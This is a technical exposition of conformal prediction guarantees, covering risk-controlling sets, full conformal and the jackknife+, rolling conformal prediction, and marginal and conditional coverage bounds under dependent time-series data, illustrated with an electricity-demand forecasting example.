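Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, provide the conditional guarantee. For each possible ceiling, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss. She then chooses the lowest ceiling such that the bound is at most 25 at that ceiling and every higher one. With probability 1−δ over calibration samples, the expected loss at the chosen ceiling is at most 25.

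Hultberg and colleagues use an argument that shows that searching through many ceilings requires no extra correction. Call the lowest ceiling whose true expected loss is at most 25 the true ceiling, and assume that its expected loss is exactly 25. The procedure can fail only by choosing a lower ceiling. Because losses never increase with the ceiling, the calibration average at the true ceiling must then also be low enough to pass the test. So it is enough to bound the probability that a single average of n independent losses falls that far below its mean. For misses, this argument reduces to the identity between events used above.

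How strict the calibration must be depends on the inequality used. With 999 hours and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires the calibration losses to average at most 5.6 megawatts, against 24.5 for conformal risk control, so the ceiling has to be much higher. Hoeffding's limit is so low because it allows for losses spread as widely as possible between 0 and 500. Losses that average only 25 cannot be that spread out, and a sharper form of the inequality that uses this fact allows an average of 17. The safety margin shrinks like 1/√n for risk-controlling sets and like 1/n for conformal risk control.

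Risk-controlling sets work for the same losses as conformal risk control, but their confidence bounds normally need independent data, not just exchangeable data. For losses that may increase as the set grows, the original conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of set size, and the average loss crosses α only once with a slope of at least m, the expected loss exceeds α by at most L/(m(n+1)). This too bounds only the average over calibration samples.

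### Methods that reuse the training data

Split conformal prediction sets aside part of the data for calibration, which can make the model worse and the intervals wider. Full conformal prediction avoids this. For each candidate answer, it adds the new input and that candidate to the training data, refits the model, and keeps the candidate if its error ranks low enough among all n+1 errors. The jackknife+ takes less computation because it refits the model only n times, leaving out one observation each time. It builds the interval from the n predictions for the new input and the n errors on the omitted observations.

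Full conformal prediction has a marginal guarantee of 1−α. The jackknife+ guarantees only 1−2α, although in practice its coverage is usually close to 1−α. Neither method has a conditional guarantee without further assumptions. In split conformal prediction, the calibration scores are independent once the model is fixed, so their quantile approaches the true one as the calibration set grows. When every score depends on a model fitted to all the data, a peculiarity of the training set can shift the new score relative to all the others.

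To prove this, Angelopoulos and colleagues use an artificial score that assigns each input a number from 0 to n−1. An observation scores 1 if the numbers of all the other observations sum to less than roughly αn modulo n, and 0 otherwise. For a new observation, the others are the training data, so its score depends only on the training set. With probability close to α, every new observation scores 1. Each training observation's sum leaves out a different number, so fewer than a fraction α of the training observations score 1, and the threshold is 0. The prediction set is then almost always empty.

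Bian and Barber show that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ can fail in the same way when the scores are ordinary prediction errors and the regression algorithm is specially designed. The risk is then at least 1 − 1/n² for a fraction of at least α − 6√(ln n / n) of training sets. For 90% intervals, the lower bound on the fraction is above zero only for samples larger than about 38,000, and it is 7.8% with a million observations. The result rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not imply that ordinary regression methods often fail like this.

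An algorithm is stable if leaving out one observation rarely changes its prediction for a new input by more than a small amount. Averaging the ten nearest neighbours is stable in large samples, because the omitted observation is seldom among the ten. The checksum is as unstable as possible, since replacing one input can change every score. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) cites a result by Liang and Barber that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have conditional guarantees if the algorithm is stable. Using this result in practice requires knowing that the algorithm is stable on the data at hand, an assumption split conformal prediction does not need.

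CV+, a version of the jackknife+ that leaves out whole blocks of data, has a conditional guarantee without assuming stability. With K blocks of m observations each, Bian and Barber prove that its risk is at most

2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m)

with probability at least 1−δ. With 10,000 observations in ten blocks, α = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the bound is 30%. An operator who needs a proven risk of 10% would do better with split conformal prediction.

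### Rolling conformal prediction

Many models keep learning as data arrive, so there is no natural point at which to freeze them. In rolling conformal prediction, Cheng and colleagues score each observation with the model trained on the earlier ones, then add it to the training data. To test a candidate answer, they compare its score with that of each past observation i, computing both scores with the model from just before i arrived. They keep the candidate if it scores higher in fewer than (1−α)(n+1) of the n comparisons.

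Each comparison is fair because the model used in it has seen neither the past observation nor the new one. But the models differ between comparisons, so the comparisons do not produce a single ranking, and the rank argument does not apply. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage is nevertheless at least 1−2α for exchangeable data, however the model changes over time. The factor of two is unavoidable in general, even for independent data, for which they construct sequences of scores whose coverage approaches any chosen value between 1−2α and 1.

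For independent data they also prove a conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ, the risk of the set in hand is at most

2α + √(2 ln(1/δ) / (α²(n+1))).

Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln((n+1)²/δ) makes the bound hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can look at the data before choosing when to use the set. The α² in the denominator makes the bound very loose for realistic samples. For α = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the bound is 97% after 999 observations, 32% after 40,000, and 21% after about six million.

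The guarantee improves if the model converges. Suppose that, from step m on, the average probability that the models rank two fresh observations differently from some fixed reference model is at most ν. The marginal risk is then at most α(n+1)/(n−m+2) + 2√ν. For n = 40,000, m = 4,000 and ν = 1 in 10,000, this bound is 13.1% when α is 10%. A similar condition brings the conditional bound close to α as well. In simulations of linear regression with 200 inputs and 40,000 observations, averaged over 100 data streams, coverage was very close to the nominal level, which suggests that the factor of two matters little for a model that converges.

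## Dependent data: bounding the risk averaged over training sequences

If the operator calibrates on every hour instead of on widely spaced ones, split conformal prediction loses its exact marginal guarantee, but it loses little coverage on average if the dependence fades over a time that is short compared with the calibration period. Barber and Pananjady prove this for the unmodified method, using a version of the rank argument that moves whole blocks of scores instead of single ones.

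### Deleting scores and switching blocks

With 999 calibration scores and the new score placed last, we have 1,000 scores. For α = 0.1, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is not among the 100 largest. If the scores were exchangeable, swapping the new score with any earlier one would leave their joint distribution unchanged. In a time series, such a swap separates both scores from their neighbours, so it can change the joint distribution considerably even when dependence lasts only a few hours.

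Moving a long block does less damage, because most scores keep their neighbours. Only the scores near the edges of a block lose theirs, and Barber and Pananjady delete some scores there. Suppose there are only ten scores, S₁ to S₁₀, and we want to compare the new score S₁₀ with S₃. We form two lists:

- S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄, S₅, then S₈, S₉, S₁₀
- S₆, S₇, S₈, S₉, S₁₀, then S₁, S₂, S₃

Each list has a block of five consecutive scores followed by a block of three, with two deleted scores between the blocks in time. In a stationary series, blocks of equal length have the same distribution. If the gap of two is also long enough to make the blocks nearly independent, the two lists have nearly the same joint distribution, although the first ends with S₁₀ and the second with S₃.

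The switch coefficient Ψ(k, τ) is the total-variation distance between the distributions of the two lists, where k is the position of the earlier score and τ is the number of deleted scores. Here k is 3 and τ is 2. When k is too close to the end for two blocks to fit, each list is a single unbroken run of scores, one ending with the new score and the other with the kth. The coefficient is then zero for any stationary series.

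Back to the 1,000 scores, with τ = 10. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the new score is not among the 100 largest of the 990 scores in the first list. Putting the ten deleted scores back can only move it further from the top, so it is not among the 100 largest of all 1,000 either, and the set contains the true answer.
2. Replace the first list with the second. The probability that the last score in the list is not among the 100 largest changes by at most Ψ(k, τ).
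3. The last score is now Sₖ. If Sₖ is not among the 110 largest of all 1,000 scores, it cannot be among the 100 largest once ten scores are gone.

Coverage is therefore at least the probability that Sₖ is not among the 110 largest, minus Ψ(k, τ). This holds for every k from 1 to 1,000, so we can average over k. If there are no ties, exactly 890 of the 1,000 scores are not among the 110 largest, however strongly they depend on one another. Coverage is thus at least 89% minus the average switch coefficient. In general,

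coverage ≥ 1 − α − τ/(n+1) − (average of Ψ(k, τ) over k).

The deletions happen only in the proof, so the bound holds for every τ at once, and the operator can use whichever value makes it tightest.

### How large the loss can be

In a stationary series, each of the two lists is within β(τ) of a list whose blocks are independent, so no switch coefficient exceeds 2β(τ). Suppose that the score function was trained on separate data and that it uses no past observations. Then

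coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of { τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ) }.

Here τ counts the observations left out between past and future, which is one fewer than in the definition used earlier.

Suppose β(τ) = 2^−τ and n = 999. Deleting five scores lowers the guaranteed coverage by only 0.5 percentage points, but the mixing term lowers it by another 6.25. With ten deletions, the two terms are 1 point and 0.2 points, which gives the smallest possible total, about 1.2 points. A nominal 90% set thus covers at least 88.8% on average. If the number of deletions is again chosen to minimize the total, the loss is at most 8.6 points with 99 scores and at most 0.15 points with 9,999.

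The operator can compensate by taking the 912th smallest score instead of the 900th. Average coverage is then at least 90%, and with normal errors her interval is about 4% wider. To choose this rank she needs a bound on β(τ), but Zhai and colleagues note that such coefficients can rarely be computed, even from a known model of the series.

Dependence lasts much longer in the earlier example of forecast errors that switch between a high and a low regime. With 999 hours, the loss is at most 5.3 points, at τ = 43. With a full year of 8,760 hours, it is at most 0.8 points, at τ = 64.

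The bound also explains why the coverage shortfall in Barber and Pananjady's moving-average simulation looked proportional to t/n. In that simulation, noise terms more than t steps apart are independent, so leaving out t scores makes the mixing term zero. The shortfall is then at most t/(n+1), or 1 percentage point for t = 10 and n = 999. Barber and Pananjady ran a million trials for each setting, which reduces the random error in coverage to about 0.03 percentage points.

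The loss arises because the new score is at the end of the series. A large score usually has large neighbours, which make it less likely to rank among the top 100. The last score has neighbours on only one side, so it reaches the top 100 slightly more often than a score in the middle. The number of missing neighbours depends on how long the dependence lasts, and their absence affects a rank among n+1 scores less as n grows.

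*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022), by Oliveira and his co-authors, had earlier used concentration inequalities to obtain a weaker bound. In simplified form, and up to logarithmic factors, it has √(τ/n) in place of τ/(n+1). For β(τ) = 2^−τ and n = 999, the simplified expression is nearly 10 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the newer bound. With τ fixed, a hundred times as much data shrinks √(τ/n) by a factor of 10 and τ/n by a factor of 100.

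The square root comes from requiring the threshold to be close to the true quantile for nearly every training sequence. The threshold's fluctuations are of that order, and the older bound counts them entirely as lost coverage. But when the risk is averaged over training sequences, thresholds that are too high largely offset those that are too low.

### Whether the bound can be improved

Barber and Pananjady also prove that their bound is tight up to a constant. For any b between 0 and 1, they construct a stationary series for which the minimum over τ is at most b and coverage is at most (1 − b/4)(1 − α). For 90% sets, coverage therefore falls short of 90% by at least 0.225b.

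In this construction, a fraction b/4 of training sequences have scores that increase by one at every step through a very large cycle. The new score is then almost always the largest so far, so the prediction set misses the true value. In all other sequences the scores are independent. With b = 4%, the scores climb in 1% of sequences, and coverage is 0.99 × 90% = 89.1%. The loss is therefore 0.9 percentage points, and the bound on it is at most 4 points.

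The dependence in this series never fades, because a climbing sequence keeps climbing. The example therefore rules out a much smaller bound that depends only on this minimum, but it doesn't show that a series with rapidly fading dependence must lose coverage in proportion to τ/n. The evidence for that proportional loss comes from the moving-average simulation.

If no two scores are equal, coverage also cannot be far above its target. Reversing the inequalities in the same three steps shows that it exceeds ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1) by at most τ/(n+1) plus the average switch coefficient. For β(τ) = 2^−τ and n = 999, average coverage is therefore between 88.8% and 91.2%. With ties, coverage can reach 100%, as it does for the identical meter readings.

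Switch coefficients can be much smaller than mixing coefficients. For exchangeable scores they are all zero, even with τ = 0, so the general bound gives the usual guarantee for the coin of unknown bias, even though its β(τ) does not decrease as τ grows. Switch coefficients can also be computed for the scores instead of the data. For example, if temperature is highly persistent but the forecast errors are independent, the switch coefficients are zero when the score is the size of the error.

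The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Zhai and colleagues point out that for the autoregression in which each value is half the previous one plus a coin toss, the switch coefficients, like β(τ), are 1 at every lag, so the bound gives no information. They simulated regression data with noise driven by this series, using between 128 and 4,096 observations for training and the same number for calibration. Coverage stayed within one percentage point of 90%, which is about the random error expected from their 1,000 trials per setting. Their own marginal bounds do not require mixing.

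### Forecasts with memory and models trained on the same series

Most forecasts of demand use recent demand. If a forecast uses the previous L observations, n observations give only n−L scores, and neighbouring scores share inputs. Barber and Pananjady's bound on the loss becomes

min over τ of { (τ+L)/(n−L+1) + 2β(τ) }.

For a forecast that uses the last 24 hours, with n = 999 and β(τ) = 2^−τ, the bound on the loss is 3.7 points instead of 1.2. It would be 24/976, or 2.5 points, even if demand were independent from hour to hour.

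If the operator trains the model on the hours just before the calibration block, the proof must also account for the first few scores' dependence on the fitted model, so it deletes another τ* scores at the start of the block. This deletion loosens the bound less than the first. If the new score is not among the 100 largest of the remaining scores, it is not among the 100 largest of all of them, and the proof never has to reverse this step. Deleting 14 of 1,000 scores raises the miss probability from 100/1,000 to 100/986, a difference of 0.14 percentage points.

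With n₁ calibration observations, the loss is at most

(τ + ατ* + L)/(n₁ − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*)

for any choice of τ and τ* with τ + τ* ≤ n₁ − 2L. In the example without memory, the best choice is τ = 10 and τ* = 14, and the bound rises from 1.2 to 1.4 points. With 24 hours of memory, it is 3.9. Here too the operator can use every observation, including those next to the training block. The result requires nothing of the model's accuracy.

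### The jackknife can fail where split conformal prediction works

This robustness does not extend to every conformal method. The jackknife uses the same leave-one-out errors as the jackknife+, but it centres the interval on the forecast of a model fitted to all the data. Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Leave a Window Out* on a moving-average series in which each value is the sum of two neighbouring noise terms. They predicted the next value from 200 observations by averaging the values that followed the two most similar past values. Split conformal prediction stayed close to the nominal 90% coverage, but the jackknife fell far below it when each value was a vector with many components.

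Coverage fails because the model predicts the omitted observations more accurately than the new one. In high dimensions, the two values most similar to a given one are its neighbours in time, because each shares a noise term with it. The model can use both neighbours to predict an omitted observation, and its squared error is about 1 per component. When it predicts the new observation, the following value does not exist yet, so it has to use an essentially unrelated value instead, and the squared error rises to about 2 per component. As the dimension grows, both errors vary less around these levels, so coverage approaches zero.

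Jiang and colleagues therefore leave out each observation and the τ observations that follow it. Each score then comes from a model trained on the recent past but not the near future, like the model used for the new observation. With τ = 5, coverage was about as good as with split conformal prediction, and the prediction regions were consistently smaller.

But their guarantee is weak at this sample size. It requires the model to be stable when a random window of training data is removed, not just one observation. If ν is the probability that removing the window changes the forecast, the coverage loss for this series is at most 2√ν + (τ+1)/n. A random window of six among the 200 observations has at most a 6% chance of containing either of the two values the forecast uses, so the guaranteed coverage is only 38%. They prove a similar bound for mixing series in general, using slightly modified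 switch coefficients.

### Shifting the data in blocks

*Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) had already used blocks to preserve dependence in the method itself, not only in the proof. Their method can predict several future values together. Suppose the operator has 364 days of hourly demand and wants a prediction set for all 24 hours of the next day.

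1. Choose a candidate for the whole day, a list of 24 values, and add it to the data as day 365.
2. Fit the model to all 365 days and compute a score from the 24 errors on the last day, such as the sum of their absolute values.
3. Shift the data by one day at a time, moving the days that drop off one end to the other, and compute the score of whichever day is now last.
4. Keep the candidate if more than a fraction α of the 365 arrangements, including the original one, have a score at least as large as the candidate's.

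She repeats this over a grid of candidates. Many regression methods ignore the order of the observations. With these, she fits the model only once per candidate, because shifting the data just means reading off the errors for another day. The method can also use overlapping blocks, which start every hour instead of every day.

If the shifted versions of the data are exchangeable, as they are for independent and identically distributed data, coverage is at least 1−α. For dependent data, Chernozhukov and colleagues need two conditions. First, the fitted errors must be close to the errors of the true model. Second, when the block scores are computed from the true model, their distribution within the observed sequence must be close to their underlying probability distribution. The second condition holds for strongly mixing series whose mixing coefficients have a finite sum. These coefficients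 compare the probability that a past and a future event both occur with the product of their separate probabilities. Strong mixing is a weaker requirement than β-mixing.

The bound is looser than Barber and Pananjady's because the second condition requires the empirical distribution of scores to be accurate in nearly every sequence. Optimising the inequality in the proof gives a loss of order K^(−1/3) for K non-overlapping blocks, up to logarithms. With 1,000 blocks, the bound exceeds 100% even if the blocks are independent and the model is perfect. Reducing it to 10 percentage points would take about 60 million blocks.

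The method did far better in simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues. They simulated a regression with 100 features, only five of which mattered, and autoregressive errors with coefficients between 0 and 0.95. They used series of 100 and 200 observations and 2,000 simulation runs. Coverage was very close to 90% for most autoregressive coefficients and fell short only when the coefficient was very high. The intervals also became shorter when the coefficient rose above about 0.6. The simulation tested only blocks of one observation.

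### Thinning the calibration data

A simpler way to reduce dependence is to keep only every Kth calibration score. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, analyse this method, which they call K-split conformal prediction. They focus on Markov chains, in which the next observation depends on the past only through the current one. The proof replaces the roughly n/K remaining scores with independent ones, at a cost governed by β(K) for each, and then applies the ordinary rank argument. If the series is stationary and the model comes from separate data, the coverage loss is at most

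2(n/K) β(K).

Training the model on the same series adds terms similar to those in Barber and Pananjady's bound.

A large K makes the remaining scores nearly independent but leaves few of them, so the rounding in the rank can raise coverage by up to K/n. For the two-regime errors and a year of data, Zheng and Proutiere's formula gives K = 107. The operator keeps 81 scores, about one every four and a half days, and loses at most 0.1 points of average coverage.

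Zheng and Proutiere state that optimal thinning gives a loss of order t/(n ln n), where t is the mixing time of the chain. Substituting their formula for K into the bound gives t/n instead, but a slightly larger K recovers the rate they state. For split conformal prediction without thinning, they prove a loss of at most order √(t ln n/n), so thinning appears to reduce the loss by a factor of more than √n. However, Barber and Pananjady's later result implies a loss of order t ln n/n for the same chains without thinning, so the bounds with and without thinning differ only by logarithmic factors in n.

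| Method and bound | Assumptions about the series and model | Order of the coverage loss | Bound for a year of two-regime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, earlier bound | β-mixing, any model | √(t/n), up to logarithms | about 8 points, ignoring constants and logarithms |
| Split conformal, Barber and Pananjady | Stationary and β-mixing, any model | t ln n/n | 0.8 points |
| Thinned, Zheng and Proutiere | Markov chain that mixes exponentially fast, any model | t/(n ln n) | 0.1 points |
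| Block permutation, Chernozhukov and colleagues | Strongly mixing with summable coefficients, accurate model | K^(−1/3) for K blocks, up to logarithms | no useful bound |

Zheng and Proutiere compared the methods on two simulated chains: a random walk around a circle of 20 states and an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9. They trained each model on 10,000 observations and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Thinning gave higher coverage than ordinary split conformal prediction, but it covered more than intended when few scores remained. They reduced this excess by adjusting the quantile for rounding. Coverage approached the target for all the methods as the calibration data grew.

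On real data, they found little difference between the methods. They predicted minute-by-minute changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swedish krona, using one month of data for training and another for calibration. They also predicted hourly changes in French electricity prices, using 18 months of data for training and another 18 for calibration. Every method's coverage was close to the target on both series, so thinning could hardly improve it.

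To choose K for these series, they estimated the mixing rate from how quickly the autocorrelations faded. This is risky in general, because autocorrelations can also fade quickly in a series that is not β-mixing, such as the coin-toss autoregression. For such a series, the thinning bound is useless for every K.

### Variation between training sequences

Thinning also makes the threshold less stable. Zheng and Proutiere's bound on its distance from the true quantile grows from order √(t/n) to order √(t ln n/n). In the two-regime example, the 81 remaining scores are nearly independent, so we can calculate how coverage on a fresh draw varies across training sequences. It averages 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and is below 90% for about 43% of them. Even if an operator knows that the average loss is at most 0.1 points, her own set could cover 94% or 86%.

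Barber and Pananjady's theorem leaves the same question open for the unthinned set, since it bounds only the risk averaged over training sequences. In the meter example, every switch coefficient is zero, so the theorem gives the full marginal guarantee, even though the operator's set may miss most fresh draws from the batch.

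## Dependent data: bounding the fresh-draw risk of the set in hand

With dependent data, bounding the fresh-draw risk of one frozen interval is much harder than bounding the average risk over training sequences. If the operator's calibration period happened to contain few storms, her threshold will be too low for as long as she uses it.

### Counting the scores below the quantile

Let q again be the true 90% quantile of the scores and k the rank of the threshold. The counting identity behind the binomial correction also holds for dependent scores, as long as they have a continuous distribution:

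P(coverage < 1−α) = P(N ≥ k),

where N is the number of scores below q. In a stationary series the mean of N is still n(1−α). But N no longer has a binomial distribution, and positive dependence makes it vary more.

An hour is bad if its score is above q, which happens in 10% of hours in the long run. Suppose bad and ordinary hours follow a two-state Markov chain in which neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.8. The probability of a bad hour is then 82% after a bad hour and 2% after an ordinary one. Bad hours come in spells that last 5.6 hours on average, so 999 hours contain only about 18 spells, and a few spells more or fewer change N considerably.

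### Long-run variance and effective sample size

Let I_t be 1 if the score at hour t is below q and 0 otherwise. The long-run variance of these indicators is

σ² = Var(I₀) + 2 [Cov(I₀, I₁) + Cov(I₀, I₂) + …].

For large n, the variance of N is close to nσ². For independent scores it would be nα(1−α). The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give the average indicator the same variance:

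n_eff = n α(1−α) / σ².

In the example, the correlation between indicators h hours apart is 0.8^h. The variance is therefore 1 + 2(0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 times what it would be under independence, and 999 hours give about as much information as 111 independent ones. The standard deviation of the coverage rises from 0.0095 to 0.028.

For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the operator now has to calibrate at level 0.9 + 1.645 × 0.0285, or about 0.947. She uses the 946th smallest score, whereas with independent data she would use the 915th. If the errors are normally distributed, her interval is about 17% wider than at the usual rank of 900. If she ignores the dependence and uses rank 915, her set has less than 90% coverage for about 30% of training sequences, rather than the intended 5%.

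Dependence weakens the marginal guarantee much less than the conditional one. If the size of each score depends on other hours only through whether the hour is bad, the mixing coefficients of the scores are β(τ) = 0.18 × 0.8^τ. Barber and Pananjady's theorem then bounds the loss of average coverage by 2.3 percentage points. With a hundred times as much data, that bound falls to 0.04 points, while the margin for the conditional guarantee falls only from 4.7 points to 0.47.

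Dependence can be milder than in this example. In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) simulated two standard models of financial volatility, using absolute errors as scores. The spread of coverage was 1.40 times as large as for independent scores in one model and 1.97 times as large in the other, so the variance was about two and four times as large, respectively.

### How good the normal approximation is

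The counting identity is exact, but the normal distribution of N is an approximation, and so is the standard deviation of the coverage. Zhai and colleagues justify both for large samples with what statisticians call a Bahadur representation:

coverage − (1−α) = −[average of I_t − (1−α)] + remainder,

where the remainder shrinks faster than 1/√n. If the calibration period contains one percentage point too many scores below q, the coverage of the set is about one point too low.

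The proof requires the scores to have a positive, continuous density near q and the dependence to fade in the following sense. Suppose the series is the output of a mechanism driven by independent random inputs. Replacing one input changes the indicator at each later step with some probability, and the square roots of these probabilities must have a finite sum. The autoregression driven by coin tosses satisfies this condition even though it isn't β-mixing, so an effective sample size makes sense for it too.

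For 999 hours of the example chain, the normal approximation is slightly conservative because N is a little skewed. Correcting for the skew lowers the required rank by two or three. The error is larger in smaller samples. The interval can be finite only if the probability that all n scores fall below q is at most 5%. In the chain this probability is 0.9 × 0.98^(n−1), so the operator needs at least 145 hours. Multiplying the 29 scores needed under independence by nine would give 261.

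In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas work out a case in which the effective sample size is known exactly. Suppose the calibration set contains b independent scores, each repeated m times, as when it includes near-duplicate video frames. The kth smallest of all the scores is then the ⌈k/m⌉th smallest of the b independent ones, so its coverage has a Beta(⌈k/m⌉, b+1−⌈k/m⌉) distribution.

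With 111 groups of nine, rank 900 is the hundredth smallest distinct score. Average coverage is 100/112, or 89.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.029, nearly the same as in the Markov chain. The smallest rank that gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence is 946. Rank 945 is in the next lower group, and its coverage is below 90% for 6.4% of samples.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) studies the same variation when scores within a group are dependent and the threshold is a quantile of the pooled scores. When the assumptions of both approaches hold, its calculation for groups and the sum of indicator covariances give the same leading term for the variance. Peter Cotton's *The width of the conformal fan* (2026), which Zhai and colleagues mention, examines how the coverage of the estimated threshold varies when the test observation is an independent draw.

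For mixing series in general, Ramos and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the coverage and the Beta distribution that holds under independence. This distance is the average amount by which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a fresh draw, their bound is

√(2/(πn)) · |σ − √(α(1−α))| + a remainder of order 1/√n.

In the example, the leading term is 1.5 percentage points, but the remainder is of the same order and its constant is unspecified, so the bound cannot certify a particular set. It is also hard to turn a distance into a useful bound on how often sets are bad. With the 111 groups, coverage is below 85% for 8% of calibration samples, but the general inequality that Ramos and colleagues derive from the distance only bounds this share at about 54%.

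Some series have no effective sample size of this kind, because the covariances decay too slowly to have a finite sum. Zhai and colleagues analyse normally distributed errors that are weighted sums of past noise, with weights that decline like j^(−b) at lag j. If b is 0.9, the coverage of a set based on absolute errors still converges at the usual rate of 1/√n. If b is 0.6, the rate is n^(−0.2), so halving the spread of the coverage takes 32 times as much data. The limiting distribution also isn't normal in that case.

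### Underestimated correlation and samples that are too small

The long-run variance depends on the correlations between indicators, which can differ greatly from those between the errors. In the earlier autoregression of forecast errors, with a coefficient of 0.9 and the absolute error as the score, the miss rate is 64% after a miss and 4% after a hit, so neighbouring indicators have a correlation of 0.6.

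If the operator treats the indicators as a Markov chain, she gets a variance factor of 1.6/0.4 = 4, but the true factor is about 6.8. The indicators are not a Markov chain, because further misses are more likely after a large miss than after a narrow one, so their correlations fade more slowly than 0.6^h. With a factor of 4 and 999 hours, she calibrates at 93.1% when she should use 94.1%, and her set falls short for about 10% of training sequences. If she instead uses the correlation of 0.9 between the errors, she gets a factor of 19 and calibrates at 96.8%, which makes the set safe but wider than necessary.

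Even with the right model, she has to estimate the correlation from a small number of spells. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the mean spell length is 5.6 hours, and an estimate of it from 18 spells has a standard error of 1.2 hours. If her estimate is 4.4 hours, she computes a variance factor of 6.9, and the probability of a shortfall is about 7.5%. Estimates from the averages of longer blocks avoid the Markov assumption but also depend on how many spells the data contain.

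When dependence is very strong, no rank is high enough. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring indicators is 0.98. Bad hours then come in spells of about 56 hours, and a new spell starts roughly every 556 hours. The variance factor is 99, so 999 hours have an effective sample size of only ten. The normal approximation gives a rank of 1,054, which exceeds the 999 scores available.

An exact calculation confirms that the sample is too small. With probability 0.9 × 0.998^998, or 12%, the 999 hours contain no bad hour, and then even the largest score is below q. The operator must either wait until she has 1,445 hours of data, about two months, or accept a confidence of 88%. A better inequality cannot help her, because a calibration period without a storm contains no information about how large the errors are in a storm.

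### Blocking

A finite-sample guarantee needs a bound on P(N ≥ k) that does not rely on a normal approximation. The standard tool is blocking, which replaces dependent data with independent data, with an error measured by β.

1. Divide the calibration series into 2m consecutive blocks of a scores each.
2. Put aside every second block. Gaps of a scores now separate the m remaining blocks.
3. Replace these m blocks with independent ones that have the same distributions. This changes the probability of any event by at most (m−1)β(a).
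4. Apply an inequality for independent data to the averages of the m blocks.
5. Do the same for the blocks put aside, and add up the failure probabilities.

The blocks are used only in the proof, and the operator calibrates on all her scores. Longer blocks make β(a) smaller but leave fewer blocks, so an intermediate length is best.

In the simplest version, she keeps one score every a hours and discards the rest, as Zheng and Proutiere do for the marginal guarantee. A year of hourly data gives her 219 scores 40 hours apart. She calibrates at the 205th smallest, a level of 205/219, or 93.6%. If the scores were independent, that score would fall below q with probability 4.2%. Dependence between the scores adds at most 218 × β(40), or 0.5%, to this probability, so her guarantee of 90% coverage fails for at most 4.7% of training sequences.

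Markov chains allow a more direct bound. Hoeffding's inequality has a version for reversible chains, which look the same whether one runs them forwards or backwards. If the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix is λ ≥ 0, the average of n indicators exceeds its mean by γ or more with probability at most

exp(−2nγ² (1−λ)/(1+λ)).

Every two-state chain is reversible, and in the example λ is 0.8, so the inequality is the ordinary one with n replaced by n/9, the same effective sample size as before. With δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 points for a year of data. For 999 hours it is 11.6 points, so the inequality cannot guarantee 90% coverage for any finite interval.

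### Combining concentration with decoupling

Oliveira and colleagues use blocking to extend Bernstein's inequality to β-mixing series. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, Bernstein's takes the variance of the data into account. Let n = 2ma + s, where s is the number of scores left over. With probability at least 1−δ, the fraction of calibration scores below q differs from 1−α by at most

ε = v √(4L/n) + L/(3m) + s/n,

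where

L = ln(4 / (δ − 4(m−1)β(a)))

and

v² = α(1−α) + (2/a) [(a−1)β(1) + (a−2)β(2) + … + β(a−1)].

The expression for v² resembles the long-run variance, with mixing coefficients in place of covariances. In the example, this replacement makes v² larger than the long-run variance, because each β(j) is twice the covariance at the same lag. For a year of data, the best choice is 104 pairs of 42-hour blocks. Then v² is 1.36, compared with a long-run variance of 0.81, and ε is 7.0 percentage points. The operator has to calibrate at 97%, compared with 91.6% under the normal approximation.

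Oliveira and colleagues use such an inequality to prove a marginal guarantee, but their proof also contains a conditional one. Given the fitted model, let q be the true quantile of the scores at the slightly lower level 1−α−ε. By concentration, with probability at least 1−δ, fewer than a fraction 1−α of the calibration scores lie below q. The calibrated threshold is then at least q, so the set in hand has a fresh-draw risk of at most α+ε.

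A decoupling step extends the guarantee from a fresh draw to a real future observation. The true quantile depends on the training data, through the model, but not on the calibration data. The calibration block separates the training data from the test period, so treating the new observation as independent of the training data adds an error of at most a mixing coefficient at a very long gap. Marginal coverage is therefore at least 1−α−ε−δ minus that coefficient. The proof does not require comparing the new score with the calibration scores just before it.

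The same argument extends to a whole test period. If the fraction of test scores below a fixed threshold also concentrates, the set covers at least a fraction 1−α−ε−ε′ of the test observations with high probability, where ε′ is the corresponding margin for the test data. Oliveira and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with 15,000 calibration and 15,000 test observations from a two-state Markov chain with a little added noise and varying persistence. With a total failure probability of 1%, realised coverage was always above the bound.

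Their other experiments measured average coverage at a nominal level of 90%, using a gradient-boosting model that predicted each value from the previous eleven. For autoregressions, coverage stayed above 89% up to a coefficient of 0.99, then fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. For the two-state chain, it fell below 88% only when each state persisted with probability above 0.999. These averages do not show how much coverage varies between calibration samples, and as dependence increases, that variation can become large well before the average falls.

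With continual recalibration on the latest 500 observations, coverage over 2021 was slightly below 90% for each of three series of minute-by-minute returns: the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 index. Larger calibration sets helped most in volatile periods. For the euro, coverage in those periods was 87.6% with 500 calibration observations and 89.9% with 5,000.

### Risk control on a single trajectory

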